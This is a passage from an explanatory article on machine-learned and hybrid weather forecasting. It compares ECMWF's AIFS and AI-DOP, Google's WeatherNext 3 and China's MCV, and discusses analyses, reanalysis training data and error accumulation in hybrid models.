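ECMWF introduced its learned ensemble in July 2025 "to run side by side" with the physical model (ECMWF, 2025), and upgraded both in May 2026. One reason for running both is that AIFS starts from the analysis that the physical system produces. When ECMWF changed that system for the 2026 upgrade, the old version of AIFS became worse, and its errors in temperature near the ground grew by up to 20%. Clare and colleagues report that further training on trial data from the new system removed nearly all of the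 added error, though a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic.

WeatherNext 3 also needs ECMWF's analysis, and waiting for it cancels much of the benefit of a fast model. Rasp and colleagues assume that a forecast is released seven hours after its nominal starting time, with at most one of those hours spent running the model and delivering the results. ECMWF's physical forecast for day 10 reaches users after about seven hours and twenty minutes. Google partly makes up for the delay by adding satellite images that are about an hour old and starting a new forecast every hour. For rain, this gains two to three hours over starting every six hours.

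Some researchers want to do without the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) describes a real-time prototype called AI-DOP, which learns from observations alone. It builds its own starting state from the last 30 hours of measurements, taken in five six-hour blocks, and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving. ECMWF runs one version at about 100 km and another at about 30 km every day. The prototype uses only part of the available observations, and real data arrive late, with gaps and errors that its developers did not have to handle in experiments on past cases. China's Fengyuan takes the same approach. If these models catch up with those that start from an analysis, weather centres will lose one of their main reasons for running a physical model.

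Learned models would still need a physical model to produce training data on finer grids. WeatherNext 3 could draw on data back to 1959 at 25 km, but only back to 2016 at 10 km. ECMWF's daily global forecasts at about 5 km go back only to 2023. The next reanalysis, ERA6, will also come from a physical model. ECMWF expects the first part to appear towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

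MCV could help fill this gap. At 10 simulated days per hour, 3,840 accelerators would compute a year of global weather at 5 km in about 37 hours and 40 years in 61 days. Without correction, the simulation would soon diverge from the actual weather, so CEMC would have to keep adjusting it with observations or restart it often from a reanalysis, which would add computing time. But CEMC would have to do this only once, and a network trained on the result could then produce 5 km forecasts with far less computation. CEMC and Sugon did not mention such a plan in September.

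Learned ensembles are another reason to use a 5 km MCV mainly for the first five days, because Fengqing can produce an ensemble for the later days with a tiny fraction of the computing.

### Combining the two

In one kind of hybrid, a neural network replaces some of a physical model's parameterizations. Developers often train it on a simulation with a finer grid, which can resolve more of the clouds. The network receives the temperature, moisture and wind in a column of air and returns the rates at which small-scale processes change them. The dynamical core still calculates how the air moves. GRIST, the Chinese model that ran at 1 km on a Sunway computer, works this way. Google's NeuralGCM, which is intended mainly for long-range simulation, also combines a network with a dynamical core, but its developers trained the network on ERA5 while the two were running together.

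Small errors can add up because the physical model uses the network's output thousands of times in a row. If a network made the air 0.0001 degrees too warm in every 9-second step, and nothing counteracted the error, the forecast would be almost 10 degrees too warm after 10 days. A network that does very well in single-step tests can therefore still ruin a forecast, so its developers have to test it inside the running model. CEMC has not published such a test for the AI that, according to 郑, MCV uses within its simulation.

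A learned model can also guide a physical one. The learned model forecasts the large highs and lows, and the physical model is gently pulled towards them as it works out the local weather. Syed Husain and colleagues at Canada's weather service tried this in 2024 with GraphCast and their own global model, and the combination produced better forecasts than the physical model alone. This would suit MCV because it uses each type of model for what it does best. The physical model would have to wait for the learned one, but only for a few minutes.

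Sugon's engineers have proposed using AI at the start of the forecast. Bu Jingde told 证券时报 that observations can never cover the whole atmosphere, so AI should infer a reasonable starting state from historical data and a high-precision physical model should then calculate forward from it. Bu called the starting state "chaotic", which is not quite right because chaos describes how quickly small errors in that state grow. But the idea is sound, and CEMC needs better starting states more than anything else to extend its useful forecasts. The Sugon 8000 could run both the AI and the physical model without moving the data to another machine. The newspaper describes running them together as something for the future, and the September forecast did not demonstrate it.

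Other Chinese plans for hybrids are at an equally early stage. In August 2026 Beijing's science commission and weather bureau invited teams to build a system that combines physical models and AI to forecast extreme weather up to 72 hours ahead on a 1 km grid. They also want a hybrid system for forecasts 15 to 60 days ahead, with a regional grid of 5 km. According to 北京青年报's *北京发布AI+气象“揭榜挂帅”专项榜单* (2026), applications closed on 4 September, eleven days before the MCV announcement, and each project can take at most a year.
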